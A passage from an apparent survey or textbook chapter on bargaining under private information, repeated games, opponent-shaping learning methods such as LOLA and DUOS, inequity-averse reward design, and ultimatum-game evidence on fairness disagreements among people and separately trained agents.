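How much do the parties lose in practice? One simple procedure is the split-the-difference auction, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller writes down an asking price. If the bid is at least as high, they trade at the midpoint. In the auction's linear equilibrium, the two write

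$$\text{bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad \text{asking price} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The bid reaches the asking price only if $v - c \ge 1/4$. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, for example, and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52. They don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.2.

The difference $t = v - c$ has density $1 - t$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, so the average gain they realise is

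$$\int_{1/4}^{1} t(1-t)\,dt = \frac{9}{64}.$$

The parties achieve 27/32 of the possible average gain of 1/6, or about 84 per cent. They miss 7/16 of the worthwhile trades but only 5/32 of the gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this example. The auction also has worse equilibria. In one, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks for 1, so they almost never trade, yet nobody can gain by changing alone.

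Laboratory results fit this account better than they fit the Coase theorem. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, McKelvey and Page (2000) had pairs of people bargain with and without full information. Pairs with private information reached significantly less efficient outcomes, and the initial assignment of rights affected their results more. Many negotiations also broke down.

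*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2002) offers a theoretical explanation for the influence of the starting point. It extends the impossibility result to goods that the parties can divide, such as the right to emit a certain amount of smoke. When the parties have private information about values, even the most efficient equilibrium leaves them too close to where they began, under fairly general assumptions about their preferences. A factory that starts with the right to pollute will on average pollute more than if its neighbours start with the right to clean air. The second part of the Coase theorem therefore fails along with the first.

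A different allocation of rights can sometimes restore efficiency. Segal and Whinston contrast the theorem with a 1987 result by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer about partners who own something jointly. In the uniform example, suppose each party starts with half of the item and the one who values it more should end up with all of it. The calculation above then gives a total requirement of 1/12, which is less than the average gain of 1/6 from the transfer. Efficient procedures exist if each partner owns at least about 21 per cent. A half-owner doesn't know whether she will end up buying or selling, so she has less to gain from exaggerating in either direction.

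When everyone has a veto, adding people usually makes an efficient agreement less likely. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that as the number of people who must agree to pay for a shared benefit grows, the chance that they get it can fall to zero, even though it is worth the cost. Each person can claim to benefit very little and hope the others will pay.

### Repetition and the folk theorem

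The Coase theorem also assumes that people keep their agreements. If the rancher accepts 2.50 dollars and then buys a third animal anyway, the farmer can go to court. But states often have no court that could force them to comply, and a small private deal may not be worth a lawsuit. Parties who expect to deal with each other again can punish a breach themselves, as the players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma did by answering a defection with permanent defection.

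The folk theorem describes how much this threat can achieve. For two players, it states that if both are patient enough and each can see what the other has done, then any feasible payoff pair that gives each of them more than their security level is the pair of average payoffs in some equilibrium. A player's security level is the lowest payoff the other can force on her when she responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

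Mutual cooperation is thus an equilibrium, but so are much less equal arrangements. Suppose that the column player always cooperates and the row player defects in every second round, for average payoffs of about (4, 1.5). If either departs from this schedule, both defect forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the column player is most tempted to defect in a round when both should cooperate. Following the schedule from then on is worth 15.8 to her, and defecting is worth 14, so she keeps cooperating.

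If the players are patient enough, the efficient equilibria in this game range from nearly (4.33, 1), through (3, 3), to nearly (1, 4.33). Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, as are countless outcomes between it and the efficient ones. The folk theorem shows that two parties can enforce an efficient deal without a court, but it doesn't help them choose one.

The threat to punish defection has the same weakness as the promise to risk a crash in a token game. Once a player has defected, both players would rather call off the punishment.

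### Cheap communication between software agents

Coase stressed that finding a partner, negotiating and checking that the other side complies all cost money. Software agents could make much of this cheaper. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies' use of copyrighted works. By April 2026 there were about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies, including one between OpenAI and the publisher News Corp reportedly worth more than 250 million dollars. But a photographer whose pictures are worth a few dollars to an AI company can't afford a lawyer to negotiate for her. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that her AI agent could agree on access, credit and payment with the company's agent.

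They also expect such markets to fail in new ways, because agents may miscoordinate, get into conflicts or collude. They propose supervising these markets at three levels, through legal rules, technical protocols and oversight of the market as a whole. This is a legal proposal, so it doesn't show how well such agents would bargain. The saving on small deals is still plausible, since no one will arrange a licence worth 5 dollars if doing so costs 50 dollars.

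Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies when agents can exchange messages easily, because it covers every bargaining procedure, including one in which two programs exchange a million offers in a second. The photographer's agent still has a reason to overstate the lowest price she would accept, and the company's agent has a reason to understate what the pictures are worth to the company.

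Faster bargaining may even make the division harder to predict. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider two players who divide a dollar in whole cents, with a discount factor above 0.99 per round. Any division can then be an equilibrium, because a player loses less than a cent by waiting one more round and so would wait to get one more cent. Although they judged in 1989 that real bargainers rarely fit this description, programs that make offers every few milliseconds probably do.

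### Verifiable commitments

A program can commit its owner more firmly than a promise can, especially if the other side can inspect it. Some safe Pareto improvements rely on this. Such commitments are useful in social dilemmas because each program can cooperate on condition that the other does, so the agents don't need a court to enforce their agreement or the prospect of repeated interaction.

In bargaining, commitment can also do harm. Take the uniform example again, and suppose that the seller's agent can commit to a single take-it-or-leave-it price. Its best price is $(1+c)/2$, and the buyer accepts if $v$ is higher:

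| Procedure | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-difference auction (linear equilibrium) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |
| Seller commits to a price | 0.083 | 0.042 | 75% |

The seller gains from her power to commit, but the buyer loses more than the seller gains.

If both sides can commit, they may commit to incompatible demands. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, players make demands before they know the penalty for backing down. They sometimes reach an impasse, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a larger penalty doesn't necessarily make an impasse less likely. The outcome depends heavily on the details of the commitments. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let the players in Rubinstein's model visibly commit to a share before each round, with a small loss of payoff that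 rises with the share. In the limit, as the game gets longer and the loss approaches zero, this reverses the advantage of going first. With discount factors of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.47 of the surplus instead of 0.53.

Parties can overcome the problem of private information by committing to a procedure before they learn their own values. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that such a procedure can be fully efficient, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that the parties can walk away after learning their values. In the uniform example, the buyer and the seller could each expect an average gain of 1/12. But a buyer who then found that she had no use for the item would have to stay in, with an expected loss of 1/12. Two companies whose agents trade every day might accept this, because gains on other trades would offset the losses. Parties who meet once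 and already know their values would be much harder to persuade.

### Disclosure and its limits

A more direct remedy is to prove what a deal is worth to you. When some buyers do this, others can gain by doing it too. Suppose that a seller has no costs and charges half of what she thinks the item is worth to the buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If no buyer disclosed anything, she would assume an average value of 0.5 and charge 0.25. Every buyer with a value below 0.5 would then gain by proving it. The remaining buyers would have an average value of 0.75, so she would charge them 0.375, and those with values below 0.75 would also gain by disclosing. The process continues until almost every buyer has disclosed.

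This works only if the seller knows that the buyer has proof to show. The buyer also risks that the seller will use the information to raise her price. In 2022 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied programs that avoid this risk by revealing private information only to programs that respond in an agreed way. They proved a folk theorem for this setting and gave conditions under which the outcome is efficient even though the agents started with private information.

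A program can prove what it will do without proving how much its principal values a good. If a buyer's agent shows that its instructions forbid it to pay more than 50 dollars for a bicycle, the seller still doesn't know whether the bicycle is worth more than that to the buyer, who may have set a low limit to get a low price. Such a limit works as a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and it can block a worthwhile trade just as the seller's fixed price did. Reliable proof of a principal's valuation would need evidence from outside the program, such as audited accounts, and for many valuations no such evidence exists.

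Even agents with no private information left would have to choose among many efficient equilibria, and they can fail to agree on one, as the two scheduling assistants did when each insisted on a different slot.

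## Whether agents that learn separately reach efficient outcomes

Unlike the two scheduling assistants, which knew what every slot was worth before they chose, learning agents usually have to find out what their actions are worth by trying them. Each agent adjusts its policy to raise its own reward while the others adjust theirs. The agents don't search for Pareto improvements, so they make one only if the game's rewards happen to lead them to it.

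### Each agent climbs its own gradient

A common kind of learner estimates how its expected reward would change if it made an action slightly more likely, and then moves in the direction that raises the reward. Suppose two such learners play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. Agent 1's expected payoff and its gradient are

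$$V_1 = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} = -(1+q).$$

The gradient is negative whatever $q$ is, so agent 1 learns to defect, and so does agent 2.

If both agents start by cooperating with probability 1/2, each gets 2.25. Agent 1 can raise its payoff to 2.40 by lowering its probability to 0.4, if agent 2 stays at 1/2. But agent 2 makes the same change, and each ends up with 2.04. If both had moved to 0.6 instead, each would have got 2.44. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the mistake to treating the other agents as part of the environment, which is correct while their policies are fixed but not once they are learning too.

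In the stag hunt, nobody gains by exploiting anyone, and learners can still fail. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both hunting stag, with payoffs (4, 4), and both hunting hare, with payoffs (3, 3), are equilibria, and both hunters prefer (4, 4). If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability $q$, the hunter gets $4q$ on average from hunting stag and always gets 3 from hunting hare, so stag is better only if $q$ is above 3/4. The gradient of the hunter's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of hunting stag is $4q - 3$. Learners who follow this gradient and both start at 1/2 have a gradient of $-1$ and settle on (3, 3). If they learn at the same speed, they reach (4, 4) only when their starting probabilities add up to more than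 3/2, which has probability 1/8 if the starting points are chosen uniformly at random.

Random exploration doesn't solve this. Suppose the hunters usually choose the better reply to each other but sometimes make mistakes, and that the more a mistake reduces a hunter's payoff, the rarer it is. A hunter loses 1 by switching to hare when both hunt stag, but 3 by switching to stag when both hunt hare. The pair therefore leaves the good equilibrium more easily than the bad one, and if mistakes are rare it spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Game theorists call (3, 3) the risk-dominant equilibrium.

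Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two motives for defecting. An agent may defect to exploit a cooperator (greed) or to avoid being the only one who cooperates (fear). The prisoner's dilemma involves both, Chicken only greed, and the stag hunt only fear.

### No-regret learning and the price of anarchy

Some learning methods come with a guarantee that holds in every game. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the most it could have gained per round by playing one fixed action $a$ throughout, given what the others did:

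$$R_i = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\big].$$

A no-regret method brings this down to zero or below in the long run, however the others behave. If every agent uses one, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are the probability distributions $\sigma$ over joint actions for which

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\sigma[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \text{ for every agent } i \text{ and every fixed action } a_i'.$$

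The no-regret guarantee only rules out gains that an agent could make alone. Two hunters who always hunt hare have no regret, because either would have got 0 by hunting stag alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee requires a bad outcome, since an agent that keeps cooperating in a fixed share of rounds would always have done better by defecting in them. Even two agents that cooperate in every round because each would punish a defection have a regret of 2 per round. Each got 3, and regret is calculated as if it could have defected every time for 5 without being punished.

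How much can separate learners lose? Computer scientists measure this by the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The usual example is a network with two roads that the economist Arthur Pigou described. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes $x$ hours if a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and everyone needs an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be

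$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = \tfrac{3}{4},$$

so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Tim Roughgarden showed in 2015 that, in a class of games he called smooth, the same bound covers the average result of no-regret learning. For road networks in which travel times rise linearly with traffic, the bound is 4/3, so separately trained navigation apps would waste at most a third of the minimum travel time.

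A toll on the narrow road equal to the delay that each driver causes would produce the efficient split. But each driver on that road would then spend half an hour driving and pay a toll worth another half hour, so nobody would be better off. The whole gain would be toll revenue, and somebody would have to decide who gets it.

Other games have no such low bound. When payoffs are gains, the price of anarchy is the best total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, which is 8/6 in the stag hunt and 6/2 in the prisoner's dilemma. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, and is 1 in the stag hunt but still 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents in the stag hunt can therefore reach the best total by settling on the right equilibrium, while agents in the prisoner's dilemma need policies that respond to earlier rounds, or different rewards.

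### Reciprocity

The best-known policy that responds to earlier rounds is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action. Suppose agent 2 faces tit-for-tat and cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. From the second round on, tit-for-tat also cooperates with probability $q$, so agent 2's average payoff is

$$3q^2 + 5q(1-q) + (1-q)^2 = 1 + 3q - q^2.$$

This rises with $q$ all the way to 1. A patient learner that would learn to defect against a fixed partner therefore learns to cooperate, because any change in its behaviour soon changes its partner's too.

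If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average a payoff of 2.5 instead of 3. Baumann notes that more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat avoid this escalation. But with these payoffs, a player who forgives more than one defection in three gives the partner a reason to defect occasionally.

In a video game, no single action amounts to cooperation, so in 2017 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich trained one cooperative policy and one defecting policy, and had the agent switch between them according to its partner's behaviour. Baumann proposes a gradual version, in which the agent estimates how cooperative its partner is from the partner's actions or its own rewards, and roughly matches that level. Both designs require somebody to define cooperation first.

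### Anticipating the partner's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, got reciprocity without programming it in. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which climbs its own gradient and treats everyone else as fixed. If the agents' policies have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the partner's next step will be $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$. A LOLA agent maximises its payoff after that step, $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, which leads to the update

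$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

Here $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. A naive learner uses only the first two terms. The last term multiplies agent 1's effect on its partner's learning by what agent 1 gains when the partner changes.

In the stag hunt, this term adds $16\eta p$ to the gradient. If both agents start at 1/2 and $\eta = 0.2$, the gradient changes from $-1$ to $0.6$, and they learn to hunt stag. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, however, the term adds $-\eta(4-p)$ and makes agent 1 defect sooner, because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. LOLA can help in the prisoner's dilemma only if the policies can respond to earlier rounds.

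Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of −1 per round, and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for naive learners.

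"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could, whereas about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

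Agents reached the 80 per cent figure only when each knew its partner's exact policy parameters. When they had to estimate these from the partner's actions, the figure fell to about 60 per cent. LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. LOLA can even move agents away from a stable solution they have reached. *COLA* searches for a pair of update rules that are consistent with each other, and an earlier method, SOS, mixes LOLA with a more stable rule.

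*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) separates methods like these, which calculate the partner's next update, from methods that learn by experience how to influence a partner over many updates. The best known of the latter is M-FOS (2022), which has an outer agent that sets the policy of an inner one. The methods differ a good deal in what they must know:

| Method | How it influences the partner's learning | What it needs during play |
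|---|---|---|
| LOLA (2017) | Calculates the partner's next learning step | The partner's policy or a model of it, its payoffs and its learning rule |
| M-FOS (2022) | An outer agent chooses the inner agent's next policy | Both policies in simple games, both agents' rewards in the Coin Game |
| SHAPER (2024) | One network with a memory of earlier episodes | Its own history |
| Advantage Alignment (2025) | Adds a reciprocal term to ordinary learning | Estimates of how good each action is for the partner |
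| DUOS (2026) | Uses an update rule found by training | Its own payoffs and the record of play |

Advantage Alignment shows most clearly what these methods have in common. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in that situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula that replaces the advantage in ordinary training. For two agents it is

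$$A_1^*(t) = A_1(t) + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_1(k)\Big)A_2(t),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If things have gone well for agent 1 so far, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that are good for agent 2. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt agent 2. This is close to tit-for-tat, but it works with several agents and continuous actions.

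### A learned rule that cooperates and exploits

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network, DUOS, to be an agent's update rule. After each match of 20 rounds, DUOS takes the agent's own experience and payoffs as input and outputs changes to the agent's policy. They trained it to maximise the agent's return over a lifetime of matches. Its initial training partners were copies of itself, naive learners, and agents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected.

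In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8 per cent by the end. Agents from separate training runs did about as well together, which is better evidence of cooperation than self-play alone. Self-interest doesn't fully explain this cooperation, because when DUOS trained with a copy, each copy's objective was the average of their two payoffs, which favoured a high total.

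Against a naive learner, DUOS ended up cooperating in only 16.4 per cent of rounds, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. With these frequencies, the naive learner can get at most about 0.63 per round, less than the 1 it would get if both always defected, and DUOS gets about 4.4. Shaping thus moved the pair close to (5, 0), which is efficient but not a Pareto improvement on mutual defection. By contrast, in the 2017 tests of LOLA, a LOLA agent got −1.28 and its naive partner −1.54, so both did better than the −2 each would get from mutual defection.

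Lee and colleagues also held a tournament in five games. DUOS had the best average score among the methods that entered all five, but its record was uneven:

- In the prisoner's dilemma it came first. LOLA, using a model of its partner, came second, ahead of both M-FOS and SHAPER.
- In the stag hunt, with the same payoffs as above, a rule trained only on the prisoner's dilemma averaged 3.42 per round and came fifth. M-FOS won with 0.25 more.
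- In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER drove straight on and DUOS didn't yield, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners.
- In the Coin Game, the rule that DUOS discovered was nearly identical to ordinary learning, and it came third of five.

The tournament did not include Advantage Alignment or *LOQA* (2024), which also relies on estimates of the partner's values, because neither passed Lee and colleagues' checks against the published results. LOLA's original experiments are now mostly of historical interest because newer methods need less information, but no successor is reliably better in every game.

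### Choosing the better equilibrium

Stag hunters don't need to influence each other's learning if both simply aim for the better equilibrium. Pareto Actor-Critic, which Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht proposed in 2022, has each agent learn the value $Q_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ of every combination of actions. The agent then favours the action that would be best if the others did what suited it most:

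$$\max_{a_i}\,\max_{a_{-i}}\; Q_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

In the stag hunt, stag scores 4 and hare scores 3, so both agents hunt stag. An agent that hunts stag may get nothing if its partner learns in the ordinary way, so the method requires all agents to use it. They must also observe one another's actions during training.

The same optimism fails when interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent assumes that the other will cooperate, defects to get 5, and ends up with 1. In Bach or Stravinsky, each agent goes to its own favourite concert and both get 0. Christianos and colleagues designed the method only for games in which all agents agree on the best outcome. In tests on such games, it often found that outcome when standard methods didn't.

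Another approach is to give each agent a share of its partner's reward. If each stag hunter maximises the average of their two payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice when the partner hunts stag with probability above 3/8, rather than 3/4, and learners who start by hunting stag with probability 1/2 reach (4, 4). Peysakhovich and Lerer proved in 2017 that rewards of this kind make learners more likely to converge to the good equilibrium.

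An outside planner can also get learners to cooperate by giving them extra rewards. Baumann trained a planner that predicts how its rewards will change the agents' next learning step. In some games the agents kept cooperating after he switched the planner off, and in others they needed continuing rewards. This is consistent with joint cooperation being an equilibrium in a stag hunt but not in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

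### Rewards that penalise inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took their reward formula from a 1999 model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Agents in a video game earn rewards at different moments, so the formula compares running totals, $e_i^t = \gamma\lambda e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$, in which older rewards gradually fade. Agent $i$ learns from

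$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for having more, which they compare to guilt.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, setting $\beta = 0.5$ reduces the payoff from exploiting a cooperator to $5 - 0.5\times 5 = 2.5$, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection gives both agents the same payoff, so it incurs no penalty and remains an equilibrium, which makes the game a stag hunt. With $\alpha = 0$, cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates with probability above 2/3. Adding envy makes cooperation riskier, and with $\alpha = 5$ the probability has to be above 0.98.

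The experiments used groups of five agents in two games: CleanUp, where agents clean a river, and Harvest, where they are tempted to pick too many apples. An agent could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. Ordinary learners did badly in both games.

In CleanUp, groups of guilty agents learned to have two members do most of the cleaning, and the group's total reward rose. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five prevented overharvesting by fining the others. The fines used up much of the group's gain. Guilt avoided this waste, but nearly every agent had to be guilty for it to work, since selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

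Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for equality. For two agents with non-negative returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, agent 1 maximises

$$u_1 = \big(\alpha R_1^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)R_2^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own return. At $\rho = 1$ the agent ignores inequality, and as $\rho$ falls the agent gives more weight to whoever has less. The formula uses expected future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues used past rewards.

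In a difficult version of CleanUp, in which the cleaning tool failed half the time, Wei and colleagues ran each method ten times with two agents:

| Agents trained on | Group reward per step | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |
| Group reward | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |

As in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents trained on the group's reward didn't maximize it. The successful agents put a weight of 0.3 on their own returns and 0.7 on their partner's, so they would probably be easy to exploit. Wei and colleagues report that these agents tended not to punish free riders. In Harvest, the combined method had the highest group reward, 0.72, but the comparison used only one random seed. Selfish agents in Harvest had a group reward of 0.49 and scored 0.99 out of 1 for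 equality, because the depletion of the apples hurt them almost equally.

Both formulas require agents to know one another's rewards and to measure them in the same units. This is easy when everyone collects apples worth 1 point each, but harder when one agent buys electricity and another schedules operations for a hospital.

### Games with one obvious answer

In most of these tests, the agents have no reason to disagree about which outcome is cooperative. If both players of the prisoner's dilemma get 3, or both stag hunters get 4, the outcome is efficient and equal and has the largest total. It is also the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solution. The same is true of the Chicken game in the tournament when both drivers swerve and get 3. In the Coin Game, each agent can just collect coins of its own colour. Reaching these outcomes therefore doesn't show which of the rules a method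 follows, or whether it follows any of them.

CleanUp comes closer to a real dispute, since somebody has to leave the apples to clean the river. But the agents have the same abilities and value apples equally, so splitting the work and the apples equally is a natural solution. The clearest evidence about how gains are divided comes from pairs of agents that learn in different ways, where the better learner took most of the gain. Stastny and colleagues also tested LOLA on a repeated version of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, which has no obvious solution.

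## How disagreement about fairness blocks efficient outcomes

Most agreements create a gain and divide it at the same time, so agents usually can't secure the gain first and argue about fairness afterwards. An agent that objects to the division can only refuse the whole deal. People refuse deals they consider unfair even when real money is at stake.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

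Students in industrial societies don't play this way. Their offers average about 44 per cent of the sum, most often they offer exactly half, and responders refuse 40 to 60 per cent of offers below 20 per cent. To find out whether people everywhere behave like this, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The sum was worth one or two days' local wages, and most players didn't know who their partner was. The researchers left out anyone who didn't seem to understand the rules. Here are six of the groups:

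| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Hadza, large camp (Tanzania) | 40% | 5 of 26 |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

No group behaved as the selfish model predicts, but the groups departed from it in different ways. The Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia, made the highest average offer, 58 per cent. The Gnau refused offers above half about as often as low ones. In their society, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver. Ache hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for everyone to share, and Ache proposers made generous offers although nobody refused any. The Hadza, who share meat reluctantly for fear of gossip and ostracism, made low offers and often refused them.

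Henrich and colleagues think the players looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game and acted as they would in that situation. Two features of a society explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers: how much its people gain by working together and how much they rely on markets. A player's sex, age and relative wealth had no significant effect.

Within a group, offers and refusals often fit together. Machiguenga proposers offered little, and Machiguenga responders accepted it. The researchers didn't pair people from different groups, but the figures hint at what might happen. Ten of the 21 Machiguenga offers were for 20 per cent or less, and responders in the large Hadza camp refused four of the five such offers they received. At those rates, nearly four in ten deals between a Machiguenga proposer and a responder from that camp would fail because of low offers alone.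 (Five offers is a tiny sample, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

### Why people refuse

Henrich and colleagues doubt that responders who refuse offers are simply making a mistake, such as treating a single anonymous game as part of a continuing relationship. In experiments in richer countries, responders who explained their refusals typically said that they cared about something besides money, not that they had made an error.

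If they care about fairness, refusing can be perfectly rational. Fehr and Schmidt's model, which Hughes and colleagues later used to train learning agents, includes a penalty $\alpha$ for having less than the other player. A responder who accepts a share $x$ of the sum then gets a utility of

$$x - \alpha(1 - 2x),$$

which is above zero only if $x > \alpha/(1+2\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, she refuses anything below a third. A lower offer would give both players more money, but it isn't a Pareto improvement in utilities, because she prefers getting nothing to accepting it. Her refusal still leaves them at an inefficient outcome, since an equal split would have been better for both.

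A policy of refusing low offers can also earn a responder more money. Suppose she faces many proposers in turn, and they all know that she refuses anything under 30 per cent. A proposer who wants money will offer her 30 per cent, but would offer only 1 per cent if he knew that she accepted everything. She loses money each time she refuses an offer, but gains more from the higher offers that her reputation brings.

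Reputation can't directly explain refusals in a single anonymous game, but it may help explain where the preference behind them comes from. Henrich and colleagues suspect that a low offer provokes the same anger it would in everyday bargaining, and that both genetic and cultural evolution could have favoured people who punish unfairness. Fear of refusal doesn't explain all the generosity, because in most groups the average offer was higher than the one that would have earned the proposer the most money, given how often responders refused.

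### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues looked for the same kind of mismatch in learning agents. They imagined companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on what is fair. They call it normative disagreement when the systems maximise different welfare functions.

Some disputes about fairness have only one reasonable answer. Suppose that the two efficient outcomes have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), and that a fair welfare function must favour Pareto improvements and ignore which player gets which payoff. Every such function ranks (1, 11) equally with (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better for both players than (11, 1), so every such function chooses (15, 10). This argument doesn't work for the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoffs are (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky. Swapping the payoffs in (4, 1) gives (1,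 4), which is worse than (2, 2) for one player and better for the other. Bach has the higher total payoff, but Stravinsky has the higher payoff for the worse-off player, so two principals can reasonably disagree.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four environments:

| Environment | Can an agent gain by defecting? | Can reasonable rules disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
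| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In a grid game where joint coins benefit one agent more than the other, the agents get the highest total by taking only joint coins. A rule that also values equality lets the less favoured agent sometimes pick up a coin of its own.

The agents learned by one of two methods. LOLA anticipates the partner's next learning step and has no explicit rule of fairness. The other method, amTFT($w$), is a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agents in which the programmer can choose any welfare function $w$ for the cooperative policies to maximise. Some of these agents maximised the total reward, and others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. During play, an amTFT($w$) agent compares what its partner gained from each action with what the partner would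 have gained from the cooperative action. If the partner has profited by deviating, the agent switches for a while to a policy that minimises the partner's reward, then returns to cooperating.

To measure cooperation without taking sides between these rules, Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of policies by whichever rule made it look best. A rule $w$ gives the pair $x$ a score of

$$\frac{w(x) - w(d)}{w^* - w(d)},$$

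where $d$ is a failure to cooperate and $w^*$ is the highest value of $w$ that any pair can reach. The pair keeps the highest score that any of the rules gives it. In Bach or Stravinsky, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both score 1, and going to different concerts scores 0.

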